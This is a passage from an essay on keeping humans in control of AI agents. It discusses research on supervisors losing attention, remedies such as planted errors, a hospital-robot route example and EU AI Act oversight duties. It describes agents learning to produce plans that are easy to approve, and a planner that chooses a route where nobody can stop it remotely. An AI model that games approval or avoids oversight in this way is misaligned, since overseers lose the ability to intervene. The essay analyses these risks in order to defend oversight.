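Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) develop this objection in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, although two of them also wrote the 2025 paper. They argue that supervising agents weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Some readers may object that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply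 that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is under way. The distinction is reasonable, but much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports, so it doesn't establish how quickly people supervising agents lose these abilities.

Their remedies include asking the supervisor to record her own opinion before she sees the agent's, having her regularly do the work without AI, and planting errors to see whether she finds them. If she finds 19 of 20 planted errors one month and 12 of 20 the next, her manager has a reason to give her a rest or fewer requests, even if every real task succeeded. Planted errors take her time without helping the task, so a planner that minimised all human involvement would remove them.

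Suppose a hospital robot has two equally fast routes. One goes through the lobby, where it has to ask somebody to open a door. The other goes through a basement with no radio signal, where it needs no help but nobody can stop it remotely. A planner that prefers less help chooses the basement. Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 argument supports choosing the lobby, because that route leaves people in control without hurting task performance. The argument gives no reason to prefer LIFT to RECEPTION, since people can stop the robot equally well on both. It also doesn't determine how much slower the lobby route could be before the basement became the better choice.

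### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law can remove that last question by requiring human control. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 summary, people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust the system, interpret its outputs, disregard, override or reverse those outputs, and intervene.

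These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

If the hospital robot counted as high-risk and the basement made effective oversight impossible, the planner would have to exclude that route however much time it saved. A penalty for losing contact wouldn't be enough, because an urgent enough delivery could outweigh it. Among the remaining routes, the planner could still choose the one that requires people to open the fewest doors. The duty is to make sure people can intervene, and a robot that rarely asks for help can meet it as well as one that asks often.
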